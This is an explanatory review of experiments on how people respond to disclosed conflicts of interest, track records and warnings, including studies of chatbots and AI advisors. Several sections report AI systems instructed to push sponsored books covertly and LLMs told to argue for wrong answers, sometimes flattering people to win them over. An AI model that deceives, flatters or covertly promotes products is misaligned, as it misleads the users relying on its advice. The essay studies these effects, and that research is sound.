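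Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that their set-up was confusing because it put a fake video within a fictional story. Filmgoers routinely call a character guilty without thinking that the actor committed a crime, and some participants may have answered in the same way. However, participants' written explanations showed no sign of this confusion.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found a similar pattern in two experiments with 1,250 people each. In a deepfake video, a witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. Warned viewers thought the politician less likely to be guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more likely than people who had not seen the video did. The warning was only that the content was "likely to be false", so here too it was reasonable for viewers to remain somewhat suspicious of him.

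In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Viewers believed the publicity-seeker less even without a warning, and the warning lowered their guilt ratings less than it did for the doctor. With both the bad reputation and the warning, the video still had about half the effect it had with the respected doctor and no warning.

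Viewers probably did not forget the warning, since they answered within minutes. The warehouse experiments suggest another explanation. Nobody in the story named a different driver, so viewers who dismissed the accusation had no other suspect. Researchers could test this by telling half of the warned viewers clearly that someone else was driving. If those viewers then stopped suspecting the politician, the lack of another suspect would explain the accusation's remaining influence better than disbelief in the warning would.

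## Disclosed conflicts of interest and the pressure to comply

An advisor has a conflict of interest when they gain something by giving particular advice. Many professions require advisors to disclose such conflicts. Yet in several experiments disclosure did not help recipients, and in some it made them more likely to follow advice they distrusted.

### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published the best-known of these experiments in 2005, and Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes it in detail. Some of the 147 students estimated the value of six jars of coins after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others were advisors, who could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

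Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Advisors in one group also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, so they had no conflict. In the other two groups, advisors earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of these two groups, estimators were told this in a large-type note under the advice. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
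|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

The researchers concluded that advisors exaggerate more once they have disclosed a conflict, and that recipients discount the advice too little to make up for it. The experiment supports the conclusion about advisors well. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed, and those with a disclosed one suggested $7.10 more. Advisors who disclosed a conflict may have expected the estimator to discount their advice and inflated it to compensate, and may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who knew to be careful. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah,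 2011) reports a later experiment in which people judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came before it.

The evidence about recipients is weaker. On average, estimators who did not know of the conflict guessed $3.35 below the advice, which almost exactly offset the exaggeration. Those who knew guessed $6.02 below it, about a dollar too little to offset the exaggeration in the advice they received. The researchers' own measure of discounting also rose with disclosure, but the increase was not statistically reliable.

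Advisors also tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Estimators who knew of the conflict were almost exactly right on average, but their errors on individual jars were larger, with some estimates too high and others too low.

Cain and colleagues then ran a similar study with 261 people and four Pittsburgh houses. Advisors' private estimates were more accurate for these houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisors with a conflict suggested about $236,000 when they kept it to themselves and $255,000 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. Estimators again earned less when they knew of the conflict.

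Sah repeated the house-price study in 2019, and advisors again gave more biased advice after disclosing their conflict of interest. Sah found little or no effect on recipients, according to *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, FORRT's entry in a database of replications. Knowing of the conflict did not clearly change how high or how accurate their guesses were, or how much they discounted the advice. But when Sah pooled the two studies, recipients earned less with disclosure.

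The claim that advisors exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict has held up, at least for this kind of task. Disclosure can hurt recipients because the advice gets worse while they treat it much as before. These studies don't show that people handle the same advice worse once they know about a conflict.

*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure can reduce advisors' bias, rather than increase it, when they think their profession expects them to put clients first. Disclosing apparently reminds them of that expectation.

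### Following advice that people distrust

In the coin-jar study, recipients had little information of their own. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), by contrast, mostly used choices in which recipients could see that the advice was bad. In each of six experiments, a stranger handed the participant a list of the prizes in two lotteries and recommended one. Lottery A was clearly better, and 98% of people in a trial run for the first experiment preferred it. But most advisors could win something only if the participant chose B. Some had to tell the participant this in writing, ending with the words "it is in my interest that you choose die B".

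In the first experiment, participants who read this trusted the advice less. When asked whether the advisor had put their interests first, they averaged 2.86 on a five-point agreement scale, compared with 3.35 among those who did not know of the conflict. They were also less pleased with their choice. Yet 81% of them followed a recommendation to take the worse lottery, compared with 53% of the others. The table shows the percentage of people who followed that recommendation in four of the experiments. Each percentage is based on about 20 to 40 people.

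| Situation | Conflict not disclosed | Advisor disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Small prizes | 53% | 81% |
| Larger prizes | 36% | 82% |
| One prize in each lottery kept secret from the participant | 64% | 87% |
| Choosing in front of the advisor | 28% | 88% |
| The same people, after a chance to change their minds alone | 28% | 50% |
| Choosing alone from the start | 15% | 59% |

The researchers compare these participants to someone who gives money to a beggar but would rather have crossed the street. Once both people know that the advisor gains from B, the disclosure works like a request for a favour, and the participant does not want to look unhelpful by refusing.

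Loewenstein and colleagues also describe a worry that turning down the advice will look like an accusation. In one experiment, people imagined being a patient and listened to a recorded doctor recommend a treatment. Those who heard that the doctor would profit from it trusted him less, but said they would feel more uncomfortable refusing, because he might think they were calling him corrupt.

The favour explanation fits the lottery experiments better, because an advisor who has just written down a selfish motive is unlikely to be insulted when someone notices it. Fear of making an accusation is more plausible with doctors and other professionals, whom people expect to act in their clients' interests. Distrust sometimes outweighs this fear. In later experiments with imagined doctors, disclosure mostly made people less willing to follow the advice. But when a real interviewer on a ferry recommended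 a lottery over a certain $5, 42% of passengers took the lottery if he mentioned his bonus, compared with 20% if he did not.

The pressure weakened when participants learned of the conflict from someone other than the advisor. In one experiment, 84% followed the bad advice when the advisor disclosed the conflict, but only 52% did when they read about it in the researchers' instructions. In another, 92% followed the advice when the advisor disclosed the conflict. When the instructions disclosed it instead, 72% followed the advice if told that the advisor knew about the disclosure, and 47% if told that the advisor did not. Participants trusted the advice about equally little in all three groups, so differences in trust cannot explain why some groups followed it more often.

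Choosing in private also reduced the pressure to comply, but people who chose alone still took the worse lottery far more often if they knew of the conflict. The researchers suggest that these people still felt some obligation. In that experiment, the advisor would learn what they chose days later, when a $5 voucher did or did not arrive. Some participants may simply have wanted the advisor, a stranger, to get the voucher. The researchers doubt that kindness explains much of the overall effect, because participants in the first experiment tended to like the advisor less after a disclosure.

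### Disclosure as a sign of expertise

A disclosure can also make people trust an advisor more. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) reports a field study and five experiments with online blogs, in which a short, conspicuous disclosure competed with the rest of the post for attention. Readers who saw it trusted the blogger more than readers of a post without it, and thought better of the recommendation and the sponsor. They took the disclosure as a sign of expertise. A reader might suppose, for example, that a camera company would pay only someone who knew about cameras.

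The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. This may be why trust rose for the blogs but fell in the lottery experiments, where the disclosure was on the same sheet as the decision and stated what the advisor stood to gain.

### Why some laboratory disclosures work

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when recipients get feedback about past advice or can punish bad advisors. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments make dishonesty too easy to spot. In one, advisors knew a narrow range containing the true value, and many gave figures outside it. When recipients later saw the range, they knew the advisor had lied. In another, an advisor who gave bad advice was always penalized if the recipient requested it.

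A doctor who takes consulting fees from a drug company may sincerely believe that its drug is best. A patient who learns of the fees knows only that the doctor might be biased, and a bad outcome won't prove the bias. Cain has an interest in this argument because it defends his own experiments against later ones, but the difference he and Banker point to is real. It also helps explain the result of a field experiment at a medical journal, which Maderer (2019) describes in a university news release. Telling peer reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest did not change their assessments, perhaps because reviewers can seldom tell which sentence a conflict has distorted.

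However, making bias obvious would not relieve the pressure to comply. In most of the lottery experiments, participants followed advice that they could see was bad.

### Whether people feel this pressure from a chatbot

The favour explanation is the most doubtful part of the mechanism for AI. It applies only if users think that refusing a chatbot's advice would hurt someone they want to help. A chatbot earns no commission. The company behind it may, but people probably feel less obliged to a company than to a stranger standing in front of them. Users also usually make the final decision outside the chat, and deciding away from the advisor weakened the effect even when the advisor was human.

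Fear of making an accusation might carry over to AI more easily, because people can be polite to a machine without believing that it has feelings. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment by Nass and colleagues in which a computer taught people some facts and tested them. People rated its performance more favourably when the same computer asked for the rating than when they answered on another computer or on paper. They later denied having been polite. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) treats such findings as evidence of an automatic social response, but notes that the early experiments used simple computers, typically in a single interaction. People may find it more awkward to accuse a chatbot that remembers them and that they will talk to again.

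The evidence that people are polite to machines is also weaker than it once seemed. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?* lists one attempt to replicate a 1999 study by Nass and colleagues. That attempt, a 2020 experiment with robots, failed. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* argues that the original participants used computers mostly for word processing, so a computer that behaved socially was new to them. If novelty caused their politeness, politeness to chatbots may also fade as people get used to them. Even if it doesn't, people who would give a computer a kind rating may not follow its bad advice, because doing so could harm them.

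Researchers could test for pressure to comply by repeating the lottery experiment with a chatbot as the advisor. They would tell some participants that a company gains if they choose the worse lottery, and others that a named employee gets a bonus. If people complied only when the employee benefited, they would be doing the employee a favour, and the chatbot would only be passing on the request.

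### Sponsored chatbot answers

Experiments on advertising come closer to how people will encounter conflicts of interest in chatbots. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly marked one in five of the books as sponsored.

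| How people chose | Share choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listing them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% |

Participants were warned in advance that the chatbot would promote some products. Someone who ignored its sales pitch would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% to 27% of the time. Participants chose one more often than that, so they discounted the pitch far too little. This did little harm because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were probably no worse than the others. A real advertiser might pay to promote something worse or more expensive.

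The fall of 5.7 percentage points with the warning and labels could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a 95% interval from a fall of 12.5 points to a rise of about 1 point. The researchers also ran the two versions about three weeks apart, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Still, disclosure did not produce a jump in compliance like the one in the lottery experiments, where it added at least 22 points in every comparison with no disclosure. People could have felt pressure that distrust cancelled out, as may have happened with the imagined doctors. But none of the study's three main outcomes (which book people chose, whether they kept it and whether they noticed the bias) measures pressure.

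Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbot convinced people instead of pressuring them. After choosing a book, people could trade it for $1, and those who had heard a sales pitch kept their book about as often as those who had not. This is only weak evidence that the pitch convinced them, since about two-thirds of participants took the dollar.

A better explanation for the labels' weak effect is that many people did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments. Even with labels on the screen, people scored only 35% on average at identifying the promoted books (anyone who noticed no bias scored zero). When the researchers later explained the whole experiment, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, and by just as much among those who had seen the labels. People seem to have learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

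Unlike the human advisors in the coin-jar study, the chatbots in this experiment did not exaggerate more after disclosure. Their descriptions were much the same with and without labels, but they had little room to exaggerate further because they already used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book. The one clear change with labels was that the chatbots sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality. Blog readers had drawn a similar favourable conclusion from a disclosure without anyone suggesting it. A company could also respond to a labelling rule by telling its model to promote sponsored products more aggressively.

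*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 179 people used a chatbot with no advertisements, with unlabelled advertisements in its answers, or with labelled ones. The label was a small notice in the corner of the screen, and about half of the people who had it still noticed no advertisements. Overall, people found the labelled chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, but rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers with none. So disclosure can lower trust in a chatbot, as it does with human advisors, but the experiment does not show whether people then follow its advice less.

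Disclosure may work better when people can compare the biased advice with other advice. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, with or without disclosure, but gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. They did so only if both advisors' interests were disclosed, the conflicted advice was clearly biased and they received both pieces together. A shopping chatbot could similarly show a recommendation from a model with no sponsors beside each sponsored one. This might help shoppers notice what the sponsored answer left out, which matters because Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbots' influence was most strongly linked to faint praise and added caveats for unsponsored books.

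## What people learn from a source's past record

People can also judge an advisor by how often it has been right before. A good record is useful evidence only if the successes came from knowledge rather than luck. People can learn from an advisor's errors only if they find out that the answers were wrong.

### Buying predictions of coin flips

In *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014) had 378 students in Thailand and Singapore bet on five coin flips. The students supplied the coins, changed them twice and took turns flipping them in front of everyone, so they had little reason to suspect a trick. Each student had five numbered envelopes, each containing a prediction for one flip. Before each bet, they could pay 10 tokens, worth about 20 Singapore cents, to open the envelope for that round. Those who didn't pay opened it for free after the flip and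 saw whether the prediction had been right.

The researchers split the predictions so that some students would see only correct ones. If half of 320 people are told heads and the other half tails, 160 see a correct prediction. Splitting the predictions again in each round leaves 80 people who have seen two correct in a row, then 40 who have seen three and 20 who have seen four. Each person had only a 1 in 16 chance of seeing four correct predictions in a row, but the splitting guaranteed that about 20 people would.

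Of the 378 students, 323 did not buy the first prediction. The table shows what those 323 did after an unbroken run of correct predictions.

| Correct predictions in a row | Students | Bought the next prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 2 | 81 | 14 (17%) |
| 3 | 42 | 13 (31%) |
| 4 | 22 | 10 (45%) |

Among students who had seen both correct and incorrect predictions, only 1% to 4% bought the next one. After four wrong predictions in a row, 17% bought the next one, and these buyers tended to bet against it. They seem to have thought the predictions were reliably wrong.

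Between 72% and 89% of buyers, depending on the round, bet as the prediction advised. Following the prediction cost them only the fee, but in the last three rounds they also bet roughly 30% to 70% more than non-buyers. The difference in one of those rounds could be due to chance. The larger bets suggest that many buyers took the predictions seriously and were not just curious. Students who did well on a probability test were about as susceptible to a streak as the others.

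Buying was not necessarily irrational. Suppose a student thinks there is a 1% chance that the envelopes are somehow always right. After four correct predictions, that should rise to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/16) = 0.14

A correct bet paid double, so a prediction costing 10 tokens would then be worth buying for any bet above about 72 tokens. A student who began with a one-in-a-thousand suspicion should raise it to only 1.6%, and would have to bet more than 630 tokens for the prediction to be worth buying. The Singaporean students started with 300 tokens and the Thai students with 100. The smaller suspicion seems more reasonable, since the students flipped their own coins. When the researchers asked the Singaporean students why they had bought predictions, those who had seen four correct ones mostly mentioned past accuracy, not trickery.

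The students knew the coins were fair, but nobody told them where the predictions came from. They had to work out for themselves that no prediction could help, so the experiment did not test the effect of a warning about the source.

### Explaining a lucky streak

*When Transparency Fails* (Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang, 2024) repeated the experiment with 750 students in Singapore and added such a warning for some of them. Without the warning, 27% bought a prediction after three correct ones and 36% after four. The warning was a diagram, shown before the first flip, of how the researchers had split the predictions. Among students who saw it, 12% bought after three correct predictions and 16% after four. In the researchers' statistical model, a streak of three did not make these students measurably more likely to buy.

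The explanation was less effective when the fee went to a charity. Among students who had not seen the diagram, 68% donated for a prediction after three correct ones and 90% after four, compared with 32% and 45% of those who had seen it. The percentages after four correct predictions are very uncertain because only 44 students across all four groups saw four correct predictions in a row.

Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that people hoped a good deed would keep their luck going. People can also have reasons to donate that are unrelated to the prediction, but this doesn't explain why donations increased with the streak. Perhaps people who were willing to give anyway did so when the prediction looked most promising.

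People bought even though they knew the coin was random, but learning how the streak arose mostly stopped them. Lucky streaks also occur when nobody arranges them. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, about one in nine users who ask it ten questions will get ten correct answers. Those users may reasonably think it is more accurate than it is, because they see only their own results.

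### An AI advisor that was always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested whether people respond to a record that does contain information. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). In the first experiment, participants got about half of the questions right.

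Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text message and answered them again. The advisor was usually an LLM that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer.

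Everyone in the first experiment read a warning that the advisor "may not always be correct" and an instruction to think critically, so the experiment cannot show how much the warning helped. The instructions did not identify the advisor as an AI.

The table shows the share of people who switched on the fifth question. Confidence is how sure people were, on average, of their original answers to that question, from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (certain). "Feedback" means people learned the right answer after each conversation.

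| Experiment and advisor | Confidence | Feedback | Previously always right | Previously half right | Previously never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, LLM | 21 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, LLM | 23 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, LLM | 95 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, LLM | 95 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, fixed hint | 95 | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, fixed hint | 95 | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, LLM | 90 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
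| 4, human | 90 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people followed an LLM with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no measurable difference. The first two experiments took place at different times, but the third assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern.

The 61% and the 21% come from different experiments and should not be averaged. In the first experiment, the last question was one people had been very unsure about. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so following the LLM's advice meant giving up a right answer.

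Some people would have changed their answers without persuasion. The researchers estimated the chance of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence as a fraction. Someone completely unsure would switch half the time, and someone certain never would. This gives a baseline of about 40% in the first experiment, so an advisor with four straight errors still persuaded considerably more people than the baseline would explain.

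In the third experiment the baseline was about 3%. The 21% was not reliably higher in the researchers' test, although the gap looks large. The baseline may also be too low, because it assumes that people who say they are nearly certain almost never change their minds. A group that simply answered the questions twice would have given a better comparison.

### Whether following it was a mistake

Following the advisor after four errors could be reasonable for someone who was very unsure. A confidence of 21 on this scale corresponds to being about 60% sure. Suppose a participant with that confidence treats the advisor like other chatbots, and trusts it as if it had already given ten answers, nine of them right. Four errors would lower its record to 9 out of 14, or 64%, still slightly better than the participant's own 60%. Someone who started without that trust should have kept their own answer.

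Feedback also showed people that their own confidence was a poor guide. The researchers had chosen the first four questions so that each person was confidently right about two and confidently wrong about the other two. By the fifth question, it was sensible for people who had received feedback to switch to an advisor that had been right all four times, even though the advisor was wrong on that question in the third experiment.

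This doesn't excuse following an advisor that had been wrong all four times, and people's ratings suggest they knew its record was bad. In the first experiment, they rated their likelihood of following the never-right LLM's advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% followed it on the next question. They may have been persuaded by the particular argument while still distrusting the advisor in general.

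People without feedback also noticed some errors. In the second experiment, the LLM persuaded 88% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation when it argued for the right answer, and 54% when it argued for the wrong one. People also said afterwards that the always-right LLM had made fewer mistakes. But those who had resisted its false claims earlier were no more likely to reject its advice on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not enough to conclude that the LLM was unreliable.

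Even people who knew that the LLM had been wrong could not tell why. In the first experiment, they rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. In fact, the LLM was following instructions to argue for wrong answers. Someone who thinks a chatbot made an honest mistake may ask it again, which would not help if it has instructions to mislead them.

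### Fixed hints and human advisors

The hints in the third experiment were single sentences that gave an answer, with no reasons and no chance to reply. Overall, 17% of people who got hints followed them on the last question, while 42% of people who talked to the LLM followed its advice. When people got feedback, a good record multiplied the odds of switching by about eight for conversations and five for hints, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people may learn about a chatbot much as they learn about any other signal, by seeing how often it is right. Conversation makes the advice more persuasive, but there is no strong evidence that it makes a good record count for more.

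In the fourth experiment, some people received advice from another participant instead of an LLM. Across all questions, people ended up agreeing with the LLM 83% of the time and with the human advisor 65% of the time. A good record clearly helped the LLM but not the human advisor. The researchers described both as "an advisor", but 94% of people who talked to the LLM guessed that it was an AI.

The human advisors were unfamiliar with the subject and didn't know the participants. Even when they had to defend a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the LLM. One supported a true claim by saying that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A right answer does little for an advisor's reputation if the explanation is nonsense. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would prefer an LLM to a human expert, or that they would ignore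 an expert's good record.

### True answers and flattery

Jones and colleagues found that true claims had only a weak advantage over false ones. They pooled the first and last conversations from all four experiments and looked only at cases where the LLM and the participant disagreed. The LLM persuaded 81% of people when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. If true claims were much easier to defend than false ones, people could resist bad advice without knowing an advisor's record.

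The truth's advantage was larger when people were more confident, rising from about one percentage point at a confidence of 50 to 17 points at 90. The small advantage at low confidence gives little protection to someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject. Confidence is also a poor sign of knowledge, since 45% of the answers people gave with a confidence of at least 90 were wrong. With fixed hints, the truth had no advantage, perhaps because people had no argument to examine.

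Part of the advantage came from conversations in which the LLM abandoned its position. This happened in 8% of conversations when it had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of 1,467 when it defended a right one. Without these cases, the overall advantage was slightly smaller and no longer quite statistically significant. The researchers also note that the LLM may argue better for the answer it would normally give, which in these experiments was usually the true one.

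Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to success. When the LLM flattered someone in its first message, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, after the researchers accounted for several features of that person's opening message. They did not assign flattery at random, so they cannot say whether it caused people to switch. Flattery was also not essential, since GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

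People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat better at resisting the LLM. Those who said they knew more about the subject were no better at resisting it, although they had answered more of the original questions correctly.

These results come from unusual conditions. The first three experiments used students at one American university, and none of the four paid people for correct answers. The questions were puzzles that mattered little to the participants, and each person had only five short conversations. Most importantly, the researchers told two models from 2025 to be as persuasive as possible. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't trying to defend a false answer when it makes an error, and it may correct itself when a user objects. The experiments therefore probably overstate how often people would follow an ordinary chatbot after repeated errors. They are better evidence that people learn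 little about an advisor's accuracy when nobody tells them the right answers.

### Doctors who could see the outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether professional training helps people learn from results, in two experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

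The patients' labels did not affect their chance of recovery in either experiment. In the first, patients had a 70% chance of recovering with the drug and a 20% chance without it. In the second, they had a 70% chance either way, so the drug was useless.

| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | – |
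| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians gave the drug to more of the patients whom the AI had labelled highly sensitive, and thought it worked better for those patients. Their own decisions may have made the labels look right. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because more of them received the drug. A physician who counted recoveries under each label would conclude that the AI was correct. To discover the error, physicians had to compare only the patients they had treated, who recovered equally often under both labels.

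This explanation does not work for the second experiment, where about 70% of patients recovered regardless of label or treatment. But physicians who gave the drug to nearly everyone had few untreated patients for comparison, and some may have misunderstood the rating scale. Their ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which was the recovery rate among treated patients, not the improvement due to the drug. But that mistake alone would not make physicians rate the drug lower for "low sensitivity" patients.

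Vinas and colleagues did not warn the physicians that the AI might be wrong, and they acknowledge that many physicians probably assumed someone had already tested it. In practice, doctors can also consult medical histories, colleagues and other tests. Still, the experiments show that people can fail to draw the right conclusion from prompt, accurate feedback, especially when following the advice affects what they see.

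A good early record may make later errors harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Because everyone saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment cannot show how much that early record contributed to the later errors.

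### Why everyday use teaches people so little

Feedback is usually worse in everyday life than in these experiments. Jones and colleagues note that people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes it hard for them to notice errors. The results of advice about careers, diets or investments may take months or years to appear. People may never find out whether advice about a quarrel with a friend, or an answer to a disputed historical question, was right.

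Even when a result comes quickly, it may have many causes. Suppose a chatbot's advice on job applications raises someone's chance of an interview from 10% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, they would have to send nearly 700 applications that follow the advice and as many that don't. Someone who sends twenty and gets three interviews learns almost nothing about whether the advice helped.

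Feedback also comes sooner for some tasks than for others. A programmer finds out within seconds that a piece of code does not run, and can learn when to rely on a chatbot for that kind of work. The same person may then trust its answer to a tax question, where a mistake could stay hidden for years. Good results on tasks that are easy to check are weak evidence of how well the chatbot does on tasks that are hard to check, unless it is about equally accurate at both.

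Prompt feedback seems to help when people can get it, as in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where it came with a reward for accuracy. But feedback is not always enough. Feldman, the lawyer in the trademark case, learned of his false citations within two days and later filed another false citation.

### Hearing about errors and seeing them

People can accept that chatbots make mistakes and still think the answer in front of them is fine. When they see a chatbot get an important question wrong, they learn that an answer they found convincing was false. They also learn that they failed to notice the error, which they couldn't learn from a general warning.

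The first two experiments by Jones and colleagues fit this idea. Among people whose LLM had been wrong on all four earlier questions, 89% of those who got no feedback followed it, compared with 61% of those who got feedback, although both groups had read that it might be wrong. But the feedback was also much more informative than the warning, because it showed people that the LLM had been wrong all four times. In a fair comparison, one group would be told the LLM's record and another would discover it for themselves. The questions would also have to matter to people, which these puzzles probably did not.

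Personal experience can be more convincing than it should be. The students who saw four correct coin predictions were misled because they had watched them come true. A single bad experience can also mislead people, as when Dietvorst and colleagues' participants abandoned an algorithm that was more accurate than the human alternative.

The diagram in the coin experiment showed students why some of them would see a perfect streak even though the predictions were worthless. Its effect on them shows that an explanation can sometimes outweigh what people have seen for themselves. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't explain a long run of good answers, so users may reasonably suppose that the notice is out of date or meant for someone else.

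## Warnings attached to AI advice

A good warning about an AI would make people follow less of its wrong advice without making them reject its good advice. Some experiments found that warnings had a benefit, and others found almost none. In others, every participant read the warning, so its effect cannot be measured.

### A robot that called itself fallible

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put people in charge of a simulated armed drone. Eight aerial photographs flashed past in about five seconds, half carrying a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer, and the participant answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot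 had introduced itself as fallible and said the decision was the participant's. It disagreed half the time, regardless of whether the participant was right.

When the robot disagreed, people changed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment (135 students) and 67% of the time in the second (423 people online). Accuracy on the trials where it disagreed fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. Across all trials, the fall was about half as large, because people nearly always kept their answer when the robot agreed.

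Everyone in the experiments received the warning, so the results don't show that it failed. The word "fallible" also gave no error rate. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Anyone who believed the robot was better was right to switch, but that belief was mistaken. They couldn't correct it because they never learned which answers were right.

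People who thought the robot was more intelligent changed their answers more often. This fits the explanation that Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, had earlier given for people's behavior in the mock fire, that they overestimate how much such machines know. Mere compliance would depend less on how intelligent the robot seemed.

### An AI with one systematic error

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, compared people who read a warning with people who did not. Participants imagined they were doctors diagnosing a fictional disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was in the majority. An AI's recommendation, "positive" or "negative", appeared above each of the first 60 pictures. It was right about 50 of them and wrong about the other ten, all of which had a 60% majority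 of the same colour. The researchers then switched the AI off and showed 25 more pictures.

In the first experiment, 175 students each read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 people online read that AI systems can help reduce human error, and about half also read that these systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but had no AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of picture that the AI got wrong.

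| Experiment and message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3, general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that it is better to emphasise an AI's errors than its accuracy, but their results only weakly support this. The "20% wrong" group reliably beat the uninformed group only in the second half of the pictures with AI advice. It never differed reliably from the "80% correct" group, which received the same information in different words. Vicente and Matute also cite earlier work by Kim and Song, who found that people accepted less advice when they knew either figure than when they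 knew neither, and found no difference between the two wordings.

Afterwards, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong, which was 17% of the time. The uninformed group came closest, with an average estimate of 22%, compared with 27% for the "20% wrong" group and 35% for the "80% correct" group. Yet the uninformed group had followed the AI's wrong advice most often. They may have worked out the error rate only when asked. Even if they knew it earlier, they could not have learned from an average that the AI failed on one particular mix of colours.

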